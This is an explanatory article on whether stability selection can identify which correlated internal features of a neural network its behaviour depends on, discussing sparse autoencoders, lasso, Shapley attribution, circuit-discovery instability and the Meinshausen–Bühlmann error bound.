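# Can stability selection identify which correlated internal features a model's behaviour depends on?

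## What does it mean for a model's behaviour to depend on an internal feature?

Stability selection is a statistical method for finding the few variables, among many candidates, that matter for some outcome. It runs an ordinary selection procedure on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the variables it picks often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) developed it in *Stability Selection* for problems where variables can far outnumber observations. In one of their examples, the task was to find which of 4,088 gene-expression measurements were linked to how much vitamin B2 a bacterium makes, using only 115 samples.

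Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does by the parts inside it. A large language model has a great many parts, and many of them rise and fall together from one input to the next. The scores that researchers give to these correlated parts can change with the sample of inputs or the training run. Stability selection is an obvious method to try, because it keeps only the parts that are selected consistently when the data are resampled. Whether it can work depends on what it means for a part to "matter", and the word has several meanings that give different answers exactly when the parts are correlated.

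### Internal features and how researchers score them

An internal feature is any measurable unit inside a model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual candidates in language models. A neuron has an activation, which is a single number for each token (a word or piece of a word). The activation scales a fixed vector of weights that the neuron adds to the state the model passes from layer to layer. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. Neurons and heads are built into the architecture, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers prefer units learned from the model's activations.

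The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for this. It is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. For an activation vector a, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec h + b_dec

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. The first term of the loss penalises error in reconstructing a, and the second penalises the total size of the entries of h, so that few of them are above zero on any one input. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space. An SAE feature is one such direction together with its activation, the matching entry of h. The model's designers did not build these directions in. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that SAEs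 that start from different random weights can learn substantially different directions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis.

An attribution is a score for how much each feature contributes to an output. One way to get this score is ablation, which replaces the feature's value with zero, its average, or its value from another input, then runs the rest of the model and measures how the output changes. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate the last variant on a network that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. They ran it on a recording of rain but replaced one early block's output with the output that block had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction flipped. Researchers also use such tests to map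 circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour.

The lasso works from observations alone. It is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Let each column of a matrix X hold one feature's values over many inputs, and let Y hold the outcome for the same inputs. The lasso then finds

β̂ = the β that minimises ‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

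where a larger λ means a heavier penalty. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, explains the zeros by geometry: the penalty confines the coefficients to a region with corners on the axes, and the best fit within that region often lies at a corner, where some coefficients are exactly zero. The features with non-zero coefficients are the ones the lasso selects. It is the selector that Meinshausen and Bühlmann analyse most closely.

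### Two models that look the same

Ablation and the lasso can disagree about a feature, because they measure different relations.

A fixed model's output functionally depends on a feature if changing that feature, while holding the others fixed, changes the output for at least one input. A feature is predictively associated with a model's output or a label if knowing the feature helps predict that outcome across a given set of inputs, whether or not the model uses the feature. Functional dependence is therefore a property of the model, while predictive association also depends on the set of inputs.

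Take two features, X1 and X2, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation ρ of 0.99. Model A outputs X1. Model B outputs (X1 + X2)/2. On any given input the two outputs differ by (X1 − X2)/2, so their mean squared difference is

E[(X1 − X2)²]/4 = (2 − 2ρ)/4 = 0.005

which is half a per cent of the variance of A's output. Someone who only watches the two models run on natural inputs will have trouble telling them apart. X2 alone accounts for 98 per cent of the variance of A's output (ρ² = 0.9801), though A never touches it.

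If we hold X1 at 1 and move X2 from 1 to 3, Model A still outputs 1, while Model B's output rises from 1 to 2. This one intervention clearly shows a difference in dependence on X2 that natural inputs barely reveal. But natural inputs never come near this point. X1 − X2 has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a gap of 2 is about fourteen standard deviations.

If the models are linear and nothing else feeds into the output, a regression on two natural inputs would recover model A's coefficients, 1 and 0, exactly. But real outputs include contributions from many other components, which act as noise in a regression on two features. A correlation of ρ between the features multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99 this is about fifty, so a researcher needs about fifty times as many inputs to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

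When the correlation is exactly 1, more data no longer helps. X1 and X2 are then equal on every natural input, so the two models give identical outputs. The lasso's penalty doesn't distinguish them either, because the coefficients (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same absolute sum. The same problem arises earlier, in SAE training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The researcher may therefore never get two candidates to choose between.

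Functional dependence is the cleaner idea, but an ablation tests it only for particular inputs and a particular replacement value. If X2 is already 0 on some input, setting it to 0 changes nothing, even in model B. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a stronger example in a toy model whose true features were known. Some SAE features pointed almost exactly along a true feature's direction but were never active when that feature was present, so ablating them had exactly zero effect. Pushing the activation along the same direction still steered the output selectively. A null result from zero ablation therefore can't rule out dependence. A positive result is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may respond to the ablation. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly compensated for an ablated attention head, so the measured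 change combined the head's contribution with that response. The replacement value, metric and reference distribution can also alter the outcome, according to the review of earlier work in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026).

### The model's output or the dataset's label

A selection method needs a target, the Y in the lasso formula. In interpretability work, the target may be the model's own output, such as its score for a particular next word, or a label that comes with the data, such as whether a sentence is in French.

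When the target is a label, the calculation does not use the fixed model's output. Suppose the label is X2 itself. A selector would rightly pick X2, whether the features came from model A or model B. Something similar happens in language models, where Hu and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode linguistic properties even when the training task does not require them, and that how accurately a property can be read out does not necessarily track its importance for behaviour.

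Using the model's output as the target is a better start, because the model at least produces that outcome. But a feature can still predict the output without the model depending on it, as X2 does almost perfectly for A.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of calculating Shapley values, a kind of attribution that averages a feature's added contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed. The observational method fills in the features not yet revealed with what the known features predict, while the interventional method fills them in without regard to that correlation. The paper applies both to a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional values for body mass index were zero, but the observational values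 were not, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

The same arithmetic on the running example, at an input where X1 and X2 both equal 1, gives this:

| Credit to X1 and X2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional rule | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Observational rule | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The two models are nearly indistinguishable under the observational rule, which is a defect only if the goal is to explain the model itself. Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell far more when the features were chosen by the interventional ranking. They then simulated a drug response from 40 out of 1,000 genes, fitted a lasso, and tried to recover the 40. The observational ranking did better on this task, because the lasso had kept some members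 of correlated groups and dropped others that were real causes. A biologist would use the fitted model only to learn about the genes, whereas an interpretability researcher who asks what a network is doing cares about the model itself, as the loan applicant does.

### Two things called correlation

So far "correlated" has meant that two features take similar values on the same inputs. For SAE features, we call this co-activation. Interpretability papers also compare features by the angle between their directions in activation space, usually using the cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. We call this directional overlap.

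Overlap between two SAE features' directions does not imply that the features are active together, or vice versa. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two constructions that both reproduce the activations perfectly. In one, two features share a single direction, but one is active only when the signal along it is at most 2 and the other only when it is above 2, so they overlap completely but are never active together. In the other, two features have perpendicular directions and identical activations on every input, so they have zero overlap but perfect co-activation.

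A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, whatever the data look like. Overlap between directions is different from a neuron responding to several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two perpendicular directions rotated by 45 degrees. Every neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular.

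In practice, features with similar directions often have similar activations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on data showing which of 10,000 words occur together in stretches of Wikipedia text. When space was limited, words that occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared two SAEs of different sizes trained on the language model GPT-2. They found that directional and activation similarity agreed closely for pairs with a cosine above 0.5 (a coefficient of determination of 0.87). This leaves open how well the two measures agree for the many pairs below 0.5.

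Co-activation hampers the lasso, and any other selector that learns from natural inputs, because it makes the columns of X alike. Overlap hampers interventions because adding to the activation along one feature's direction also moves it along any overlapping direction. Overlap doesn't determine whether two features have similar effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, if the rest of the network is linear, the similarity of two features' ablation effects equals their co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the rest of the network has transformed them. That transformation can change the angle so much that two nearly parallel directions have opposite effects on the output, or two perpendicular ones have the same effect.

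### Three questions for a selection method

A researcher who runs a selection method on internal features might want to know which features predict the outcome. In the running example, X1 and X2 both predict the outcome for each model, and the researcher can find this using only natural inputs.

The researcher might instead ask which group of features matters, regardless of how credit is divided within it. The answer is again the same for both models, since both depend on the pair. Pooling correlated features makes this question easier, but a group can look unimportant on the data at hand and still contain features that the model uses. For example, a third model that outputs X1 − X2 depends strongly on each feature, yet on natural inputs the two contributions nearly cancel and the output has a variance of only 0.02. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*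 (2025) reports this pattern in an experiment with conflicting signals, where the measured importance of the group fell towards zero as the correlation approached 1.

The question might instead be which member of the group the fixed model uses. Model A uses X1 alone and model B uses both, but on natural inputs the mean squared difference between the two models is only 0.005.

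## Why do attribution methods give unstable answers about correlated features?

An attribution method can rank the same features differently between two runs for three reasons. The runs may use different samples of inputs. They may use different models, because someone retrained the network in between. Or they may use different settings for the method, including any random choices it makes while estimating a score. Using more inputs will usually stabilise the average scores for a fixed model, but it won't remove differences between the original model and the retrained one.

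### Retraining the model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Write φⱼ(f) for the overall importance that an attribution method gives feature j in a trained model f. The three properties are:

- Faithful: the ranking puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model f that the training procedure could produce.
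- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The proof assumes that, for two correlated features j and k, training can produce a model f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and another model f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also ranks j above k for f′. But a ranking faithful to f′ must rank k above j, which is a contradiction.

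The argument therefore depends on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. Suppose that swapping j and k leaves the data distribution unchanged, and that the training procedure treats them the same way. Then every model that favours j has a counterpart that favours k, with the same expected loss and the same probability of resulting from training, so each order occurs half the time.

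This symmetry argument doesn't need the features to be correlated. Two uncorrelated features that matter exactly equally would also swap places from run to run, because any noise breaks the tie. What correlation does is enlarge the noise, so that features of unequal importance start to swap as well. In an ordinary linear regression on n inputs with noise variance σ², the difference between the estimated coefficients of two standardised features has variance

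2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

which is a hundred times larger at ρ = 0.99 than at ρ = 0. Suppose the true coefficients differ by three standard deviations of this noise when the features are uncorrelated. The regression then ranks them wrongly about 0.1 per cent of the time. At ρ = 0.99 the same gap is only 0.3 standard deviations, and the ranking is wrong 38 per cent of the time.

Experiments are consistent with this explanation. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models on a breast cancer dataset, each with a different random seed. Such models add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. They scored the features with SHAP, a standard tool for estimating Shapley values. Two measures of size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their flip rate was 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if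 their order were random. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped only 2 per cent of the time. In loan data from Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86 but kept a stable order, because age was about three times as important.

The 48 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of retraining, because each seed also changed which cases were in the test set. With the training and test data held fixed, the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10 per cent fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

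They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 52 of them (68 per cent), at least one pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5 had a flip rate above 10 per cent, meaning that at least three of the 20 models ranked the pair in the opposite order from the rest. The share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among larger ones. But a dataset counts if it has a single unstable pair, and larger datasets have many more pairs, so we can learn little from these figures about how much of a typical ranking is in doubt. The survey shows that instability is common among correlated pairs, but it doesn't show that correlation is the cause, because it included no other pairs for comparison.

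Caraker and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of retraining from noise in the attribution method. Across 20 small neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, perimeter and area had a flip rate of 40 per cent. The pair never flipped when the researchers recomputed one network's approximate SHAP values 20 times, each time with a different random sample of background cases.

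### Averaging over models, and what the average describes

Caraker and colleagues propose training M models and averaging each feature's importance over them. If two features have symmetrical roles, their averages converge to the same value and the method reports a tie, giving up completeness for stability. In practice the two averages are never exactly equal, so it reports a tie when the mean difference between them is less than 1.96 standard errors.

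If the features do differ in importance, averaging eventually finds the right order. Let Δ be the gap between their mean importances and σ the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between their scores. To get the order wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, the average needs about

M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

models. For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. Averages of 25 models still flipped 29.8 per cent of the time. The paper reports no flips at all for averages of 50, but there were only 50 trained models to draw on, so each average probably contained the same models and could not have disagreed with the others.

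In a comparison on simulated data that is directly relevant to stability selection, the ranking from a single model had a flip rate of 18.7 per cent when the correlation was 0.9. Recomputing the SHAP values on random subsamples of the inputs left the rate at 18.8 per cent, while averaging over 25 models reduced it to 3.7 per cent. Resampling the inputs to one trained model can't remove the differences between that model and others.

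The contradiction in the theorem arises only when a single ranking must suit every model that training could produce. Someone explaining one model doesn't need such a ranking. For a fixed model with no tied scores, sorting the features by φ(f) gives a ranking that is both faithful and complete.

The averaged ranking may not describe any trained model. In the running example, model A outputs X1 and its mirror image outputs X2. Averaging the two gives each feature half the credit. That would be right for model B, but it is wrong for both of the averaged models, because A does not depend on X2 at all and its mirror image does not depend on X1. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models tends to learn. They advise people who are debugging a deployed model to report that model's own scores next to the average, with a warning about instability.

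"Faithful" here means faithful only to the attribution scores, whatever they measure. The observational Shapley rule gives X2 a credit of 0.495 in model A, and a ranking based on that score would count as faithful even though A never uses X2.

The theorem and the experiments on tabular data concern input features, such as the "worst area" column, which stay the same when a model is retrained. Internal features lack this fixed identity, because the neuron in a given position may represent something different after retraining, and SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different directions. Averaging over networks therefore requires first deciding which features in one network correspond to which in another.

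### Does the lasso keep only one of a correlated group?

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unevenly different kinds of model divide credit between correlated features. For gradient-boosted trees, they predict that the feature chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of its partner, or about 10 times at ρ = 0.95. They measured ratios of only 2.16 for trees with a single split and 1.32 for trees three levels deep, and describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide.

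For the lasso they make a stronger claim, without deriving it: that it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, at any positive correlation. A short calculation shows that this is wrong. Let X1 and X2 be standardised with correlation ρ, and let Y = b(X1 + X2) with b > 0. Choose β₁ and β₂ to minimise

½ E[(Y − β₁X1 − β₂X2)²] + λ(|β₁| + |β₂|)

If both coefficients are positive, setting the derivatives to zero gives β₁ + ρβ₂ = b(1 + ρ) − λ, and the same equation with β₁ and β₂ swapped. The solution is

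β₁ = β₂ = b − λ/(1 + ρ)

This is positive whenever λ is below b(1 + ρ). Otherwise, both coefficients are zero. So for any correlation below 1, the lasso here keeps both features or neither.

The claim is still partly true, because real data are noisy. Suppose we add noise with variance 1 to model B, which has coefficients of ½ and ½ and ρ = 0.99, and set λ to 0.5. As long as both coefficients stay positive, the lasso subtracts λ/(1 + ρ), about 0.25, from each ordinary regression estimate. With 1,000 inputs, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so in roughly 27 per cent of samples one of them falls below 0.25 and the lasso drops that feature. Chance alone determines which feature it drops. With 100 inputs, the lasso drops one of the features in about 73 per cent of samples.

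Whether the lasso keeps one near-duplicate and discards the other therefore depends on the sample size, the noise and the penalty as well as the correlation. *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* lists highly correlated predictors among the situations where the lasso may give unsatisfactory results. The problem is worse in stability selection because it runs the lasso on subsamples, which are smaller than the full dataset.

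### How edge attribution patching scores a circuit

Most research on the stability of internal features keeps the model fixed and changes the inputs. Much of it studies circuits, particularly those found with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

The method stands in for a slow but exact experiment called activation patching. This is the kind of ablation that swaps in a value from another input, applied here to what one component sends to another. It takes a separate run for every connection, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimated all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass, using a linear approximation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) refined the approximation in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their version works like this:

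1. Treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that contain the neurons), and an edge from u to v carries u's output to v's input.
2. Pair each "clean" input with a "corrupted" one that calls for a different answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Choose a metric for the behaviour, here the probability of verbs that agree with "keys" minus the probability of verbs that don't. The loss L is the negative of the metric.
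3. Run the model on both inputs and record u's output on each, z_u for the clean input and z′_u for the corrupted one.
4. Blend the two inputs in m equal steps from corrupted to clean. At each step, compute the gradient of L with respect to v's input, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that input changed slightly. Hanna and colleagues use five steps.
5. Multiply the average of these gradients by the change in u's output:

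   score(u, v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂z_v

   where z and z′ inside the sum are the numerical representations of the two inputs.
6. Average each edge's score over all the input pairs. Build a circuit of a chosen size by greedily adding edges with large absolute scores, then remove any that lead nowhere.

The method uses blending because the gradient at a single point can misestimate the effect of patching. Suppose the metric equals an edge's activation a until a reaches 1 and stays flat after that, and that a is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the metric by 1, but the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so the original linear approximation gives the edge no importance. With five blends, a takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so it averages 0.4. Multiplying that by the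 change in a, which is 2, gives an estimated effect of 0.8.

Errors of this kind would recur every time someone ran the method on the same inputs, so they are not sampling noise. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied them for the original linear approximation, holding the model and inputs fixed. Most of the error is the term that the approximation leaves out, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The curvature in H comes mainly from how later parts of the network respond, and is almost uncorrelated with the curvature at the patched component itself (r = 0.04). Adding the missing term in five small steps cut the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

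### Resampling the inputs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the inputs vary but the model stays the same. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: subject-verb agreement, working out which of two people received something, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each task, they created 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original inputs with replacement, then ran the whole circuit discovery procedure on each dataset.

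Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean across all models and tasks was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Some of the variation comes from the model. On GPT-2 small, they also computed each edge's effect exactly, by patching, and its standard deviation across inputs was often close to half its mean. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

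An average can be reliable even when scores vary widely between inputs. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 inputs has a standard error of only about 3 per cent of the mean. Instability arises when the procedure uses the scores to select edges for a circuit, because a small change in the scores can change which of several edges with nearly equal averages are included. This can happen whether or not the edges carry correlated signals. Méloux and colleagues did not test for correlation, so their result is evidence only of sampling variance.

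The method's settings mattered at least as much. On the year task, with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG summed scores and replaced activations with averages, and it found a circuit of 28 edges. Another version took the median of scores and replaced activations with those from the corrupted input, and it found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086, which works out at three shared edges. Yet they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 0.19 and 0.20.

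### Where the variance comes from

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the scoring rule. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as if the activation moved at a constant rate while the input changed. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in the activation at that step:

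EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the activation after k of K steps and gₖ is the gradient of the metric at that point. In the earlier example, where the metric goes flat at a = 1, suppose the activation speeds up as the input moves from t = 0 to t = 1, following a = 2t². The gradient is then 1 until t is about 0.71, and 0 after that. With many small steps, EAP-IG gives 0.71 × 2 ≈ 1.41, although the true effect is 1. CEAP gives exactly 1 because it counts only the change in activation while the gradient is 1.

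Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for outputs that are sums of separate branches. If patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, CEAP always gives the first branch a larger absolute score, but EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

The theorem is about scoring edges correctly on a given pair of inputs, so whether CEAP also makes circuits more stable has to be tested by experiment. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 inputs from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, using four models and the same three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, depending on the model, task and circuit size, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful to the full model. They did not test whether the edges that had been unstable were correlated with one another.

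A better scoring rule won't help if the model processes different inputs differently. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each sentence in the agreement task separately. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups according to how the sentence was constructed, with almost no overlap between the groups. If a dataset contains both kinds of sentence, its average scores depend on the proportion of each. Méloux and colleagues had found a much higher overlap, 0.799, when they paraphrased their prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement task.

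Sun (2025) gives another example in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. He divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, and scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B separately for each type. The scores fell into about five clusters. Problems with the longer number first were in a different cluster from those with the longer number second, and swapping the operands' lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An edge that scores highly in some samples but not in others may therefore be one that the model uses for only some inputs.

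### Different circuits, one mechanism

Conversely, circuits that look different can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The models saw a sequence of unrelated words, then a repeat of its beginning, and had to supply the next word. The task stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if patching them barely changes the output. They used three fresh datasets per condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

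Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the mean Jaccard index was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band, so most of the disagreement was already there when only the random draw of words changed. The small remaining gap might mean that the models handle rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. The average improvement on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent as large as on the added edges' own band, whereas specialised edges would have helped mainly on their own. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the added edges appeared in all three draws from their band. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow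 two different rules, and the circuits in those models differed in both function and structure.

A strict stability rule, keeping only the edges found in all five conditions, would have failed on this task. Those edges recovered 71.4 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 13.7 per cent in the largest. The edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent in every model but the smallest. So edges that the method selects only some of the time can be necessary.

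Bayat Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. If several routes can carry the same information, a method that prunes edges one by one has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the data determine which ones it keeps. The lasso chooses between near-duplicates in much the same way, but redundancy is not the same as correlation. A backup attention head may contribute little until another head is ablated, so the two can be interchangeable without having similar activations on ordinary inputs. Two heads can also have nearly identical activations when the model uses only one of them, as with X1 and X2 in model A.

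Of the studies that repeated an analysis and compared the results, only Caraker and colleagues' relates instability to measured correlations, and it covers input features in retrained models. To show the same link in a circuit, a researcher would need to find the edges that replace one another between samples, record the signals they carry on ordinary inputs, and check whether those signals are more strongly correlated than the signals on edges with similar scores that do not replace one another.

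## What does stability selection guarantee, and does that need exchangeable features?

Stability selection reruns a selector on many subsamples and keeps the features it picks often. A theorem limits how many null features it keeps on average, where a null feature is one whose true coefficient is zero once the regression includes all the other features. The theorem assumes that null features are interchangeable, which is unlikely to be true of correlated features inside a model.

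### The procedure

For a language model, one observation might be an input text, together with the features' activations and the model's output on it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random half of the n observations, without replacement.
2. Run a base selector, such as the lasso, on this half and note which features it picks.
3. Repeat this for many random halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider 100 sufficient in practice.
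4. Compute each feature's selection frequency, which is the share of halves in which the base selector picked it.
5. Keep every feature whose frequency is at least a threshold τ.

The base selector can be any method that returns a set of features, such as keeping the 16 with the highest attribution scores. If it has a setting such as the lasso's penalty λ, the researcher can run it at a range of values on each half and use each feature's highest selection frequency across those values. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the results change little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, and that the choice of penalty range matters much less than the choice of a single penalty does for the ordinary lasso.

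When features outnumber observations, 100 lasso runs on half the data take about as much computation as 25 runs on all of it. With more observations than features, which is easy to arrange for a language model, they take closer to the computation of 50 full runs.

### The vitamin-gene test

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on their vitamin B2 data, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. Nobody knew which genes truly mattered, so they made 4,082 of them irrelevant by shuffling their values across the samples. They left the other six unchanged, having picked them at random from the 200 genes most strongly associated with vitamin production.

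As the penalty varied, the plain lasso separated three of the six genes from the shuffled ones, but not the other three. When the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts held-out data, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes chosen by stability selection with the plain lasso were all among the six. With the randomised lasso, which also randomises the penalties, stability selection ranked all six above every shuffled gene.

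This is a good result for noisy data, but it doesn't show whether stability selection can reject proxies, which is the most important difficulty here. A proxy is a feature that is informative only because it is correlated with something else. The researchers applied the same shuffle to all 4,082 genes, which preserved the correlations among those genes but broke any link to the six unshuffled genes, apart from chance. No shuffled gene could therefore act as a proxy. The six could still have been proxies for one another, since the researchers chose them for their association with the outcome, and the test would have counted selecting any of them as a success.

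### The bound on false selections

Let p be the number of candidate features and q the average number that the base selector picks on a random half, counting a feature if it appears at any of the penalties tried. Let V be the number of null features that the whole procedure keeps. For a threshold above ½, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

E(V) ≤ q² / (p(2τ − 1))

under two assumptions:

- **Exchangeability.** Relabelling the null features does not change the joint distribution of which ones the base selector picks.
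- **No worse than random guessing.** The ratio of used to null features among those picked is, on average, at least as high as the ratio among all the candidates.

With 512 candidates and a threshold of 0.9, a base selector that picks 16 features at a time gives an upper bound of 256/(512 × 0.8) = 0.625 false selections on average. To raise that bound to one, researchers could let the selector pick about 20 features, for example by lowering the lasso's penalty until 20 have entered the model.

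The proof is short, and it shows where each assumption comes in:

1. Because the selector does at least as well as guessing, the average null feature has a chance of at most q/p of being picked on a random half.
2. Because the null features are exchangeable, they all have the same chance. So this limit applies to each of them, and not just to their average.
3. If we split the data into two separate halves, they are independent samples. The chance that the selector picks a given null feature on both is therefore at most (q/p)².
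4. Suppose a feature has a frequency of at least 0.9. The selector misses it on at most 10 per cent of halves, so it picks the feature on both halves in at least 80 per cent of splits. In general this share is 2τ − 1. A null feature's average share is at most (q/p)², so by Markov's inequality the chance that its share reaches 2τ − 1 is at most (q/p)²/(2τ − 1). Adding this up over at most p null features gives the bound.

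The bound is strong because step 3 squares the chance of selection. At q/p = 1/32, a null feature has about a 3 per cent chance of being selected on one half, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of being selected on both.

Step 3 also needs independent observations. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so a researcher should draw whole documents instead of single tokens. Tuning the penalty on the full dataset lets the selection on one half depend on the other half. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, prove a closely related theorem and point out that it does not cover a penalty tuned this way.

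Even when the bound holds, it counts a selection as an error only if the feature is null, meaning its regression coefficient is zero. Suppose model A outputs X1 and ignores the near-duplicate X2. If both features are candidates, X2 is null. But if the SAE never learned a feature for X1, the best linear prediction gives X2 a coefficient of 0.99, so selecting X2 doesn't count as an error even though the model doesn't use it. The bound also doesn't cover used features that the method misses, for instance because near-duplicates split the selections between them (vote splitting).

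### When are null features exchangeable?

Meinshausen and Bühlmann write that exchangeability is "perhaps stronger than one would wish". They state that in regression, any reasonable selector satisfies it if the null features have an exchangeable distribution. This would cover null features that are independent and identically distributed, or normally distributed with the same correlation between every pair.

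A simulation in the same paper shows that this condition is not enough. It has 200 features, and the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise. X1 and X2 are independent, X3 has a correlation of ρ with each of them, and the remaining features are unrelated to anything. The null features, X3 to X200, are independent and have the same distribution, so they are exchangeable among themselves. Yet when ρ is above 0.5, the lasso always picks X3 along with X1 and X2.

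To see why, ignore the noise and suppose that the lasso has picked only X1 and X2. Its penalty shrinks both coefficients by some amount c, which leaves c(X1 + X2) unexplained. The covariance of this remainder with X1 is c, and its covariance with X3 is 2ρc. The lasso can leave a feature out only if the feature's covariance with the remainder is no larger than that of the features it kept. When ρ exceeds 0.5, 2ρc is larger than c, so the lasso has to include X3. The general form of this requirement is the irrepresentable condition, and more data does not help when it fails.

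So the null features must be alike both among themselves and in how they relate to the used features. Relabelling them must not change the joint distribution of the selector's inputs, which include the used features and the outcome. A set of null features could meet this requirement if each had a correlation of 0.3 with X1, but not if only one did.

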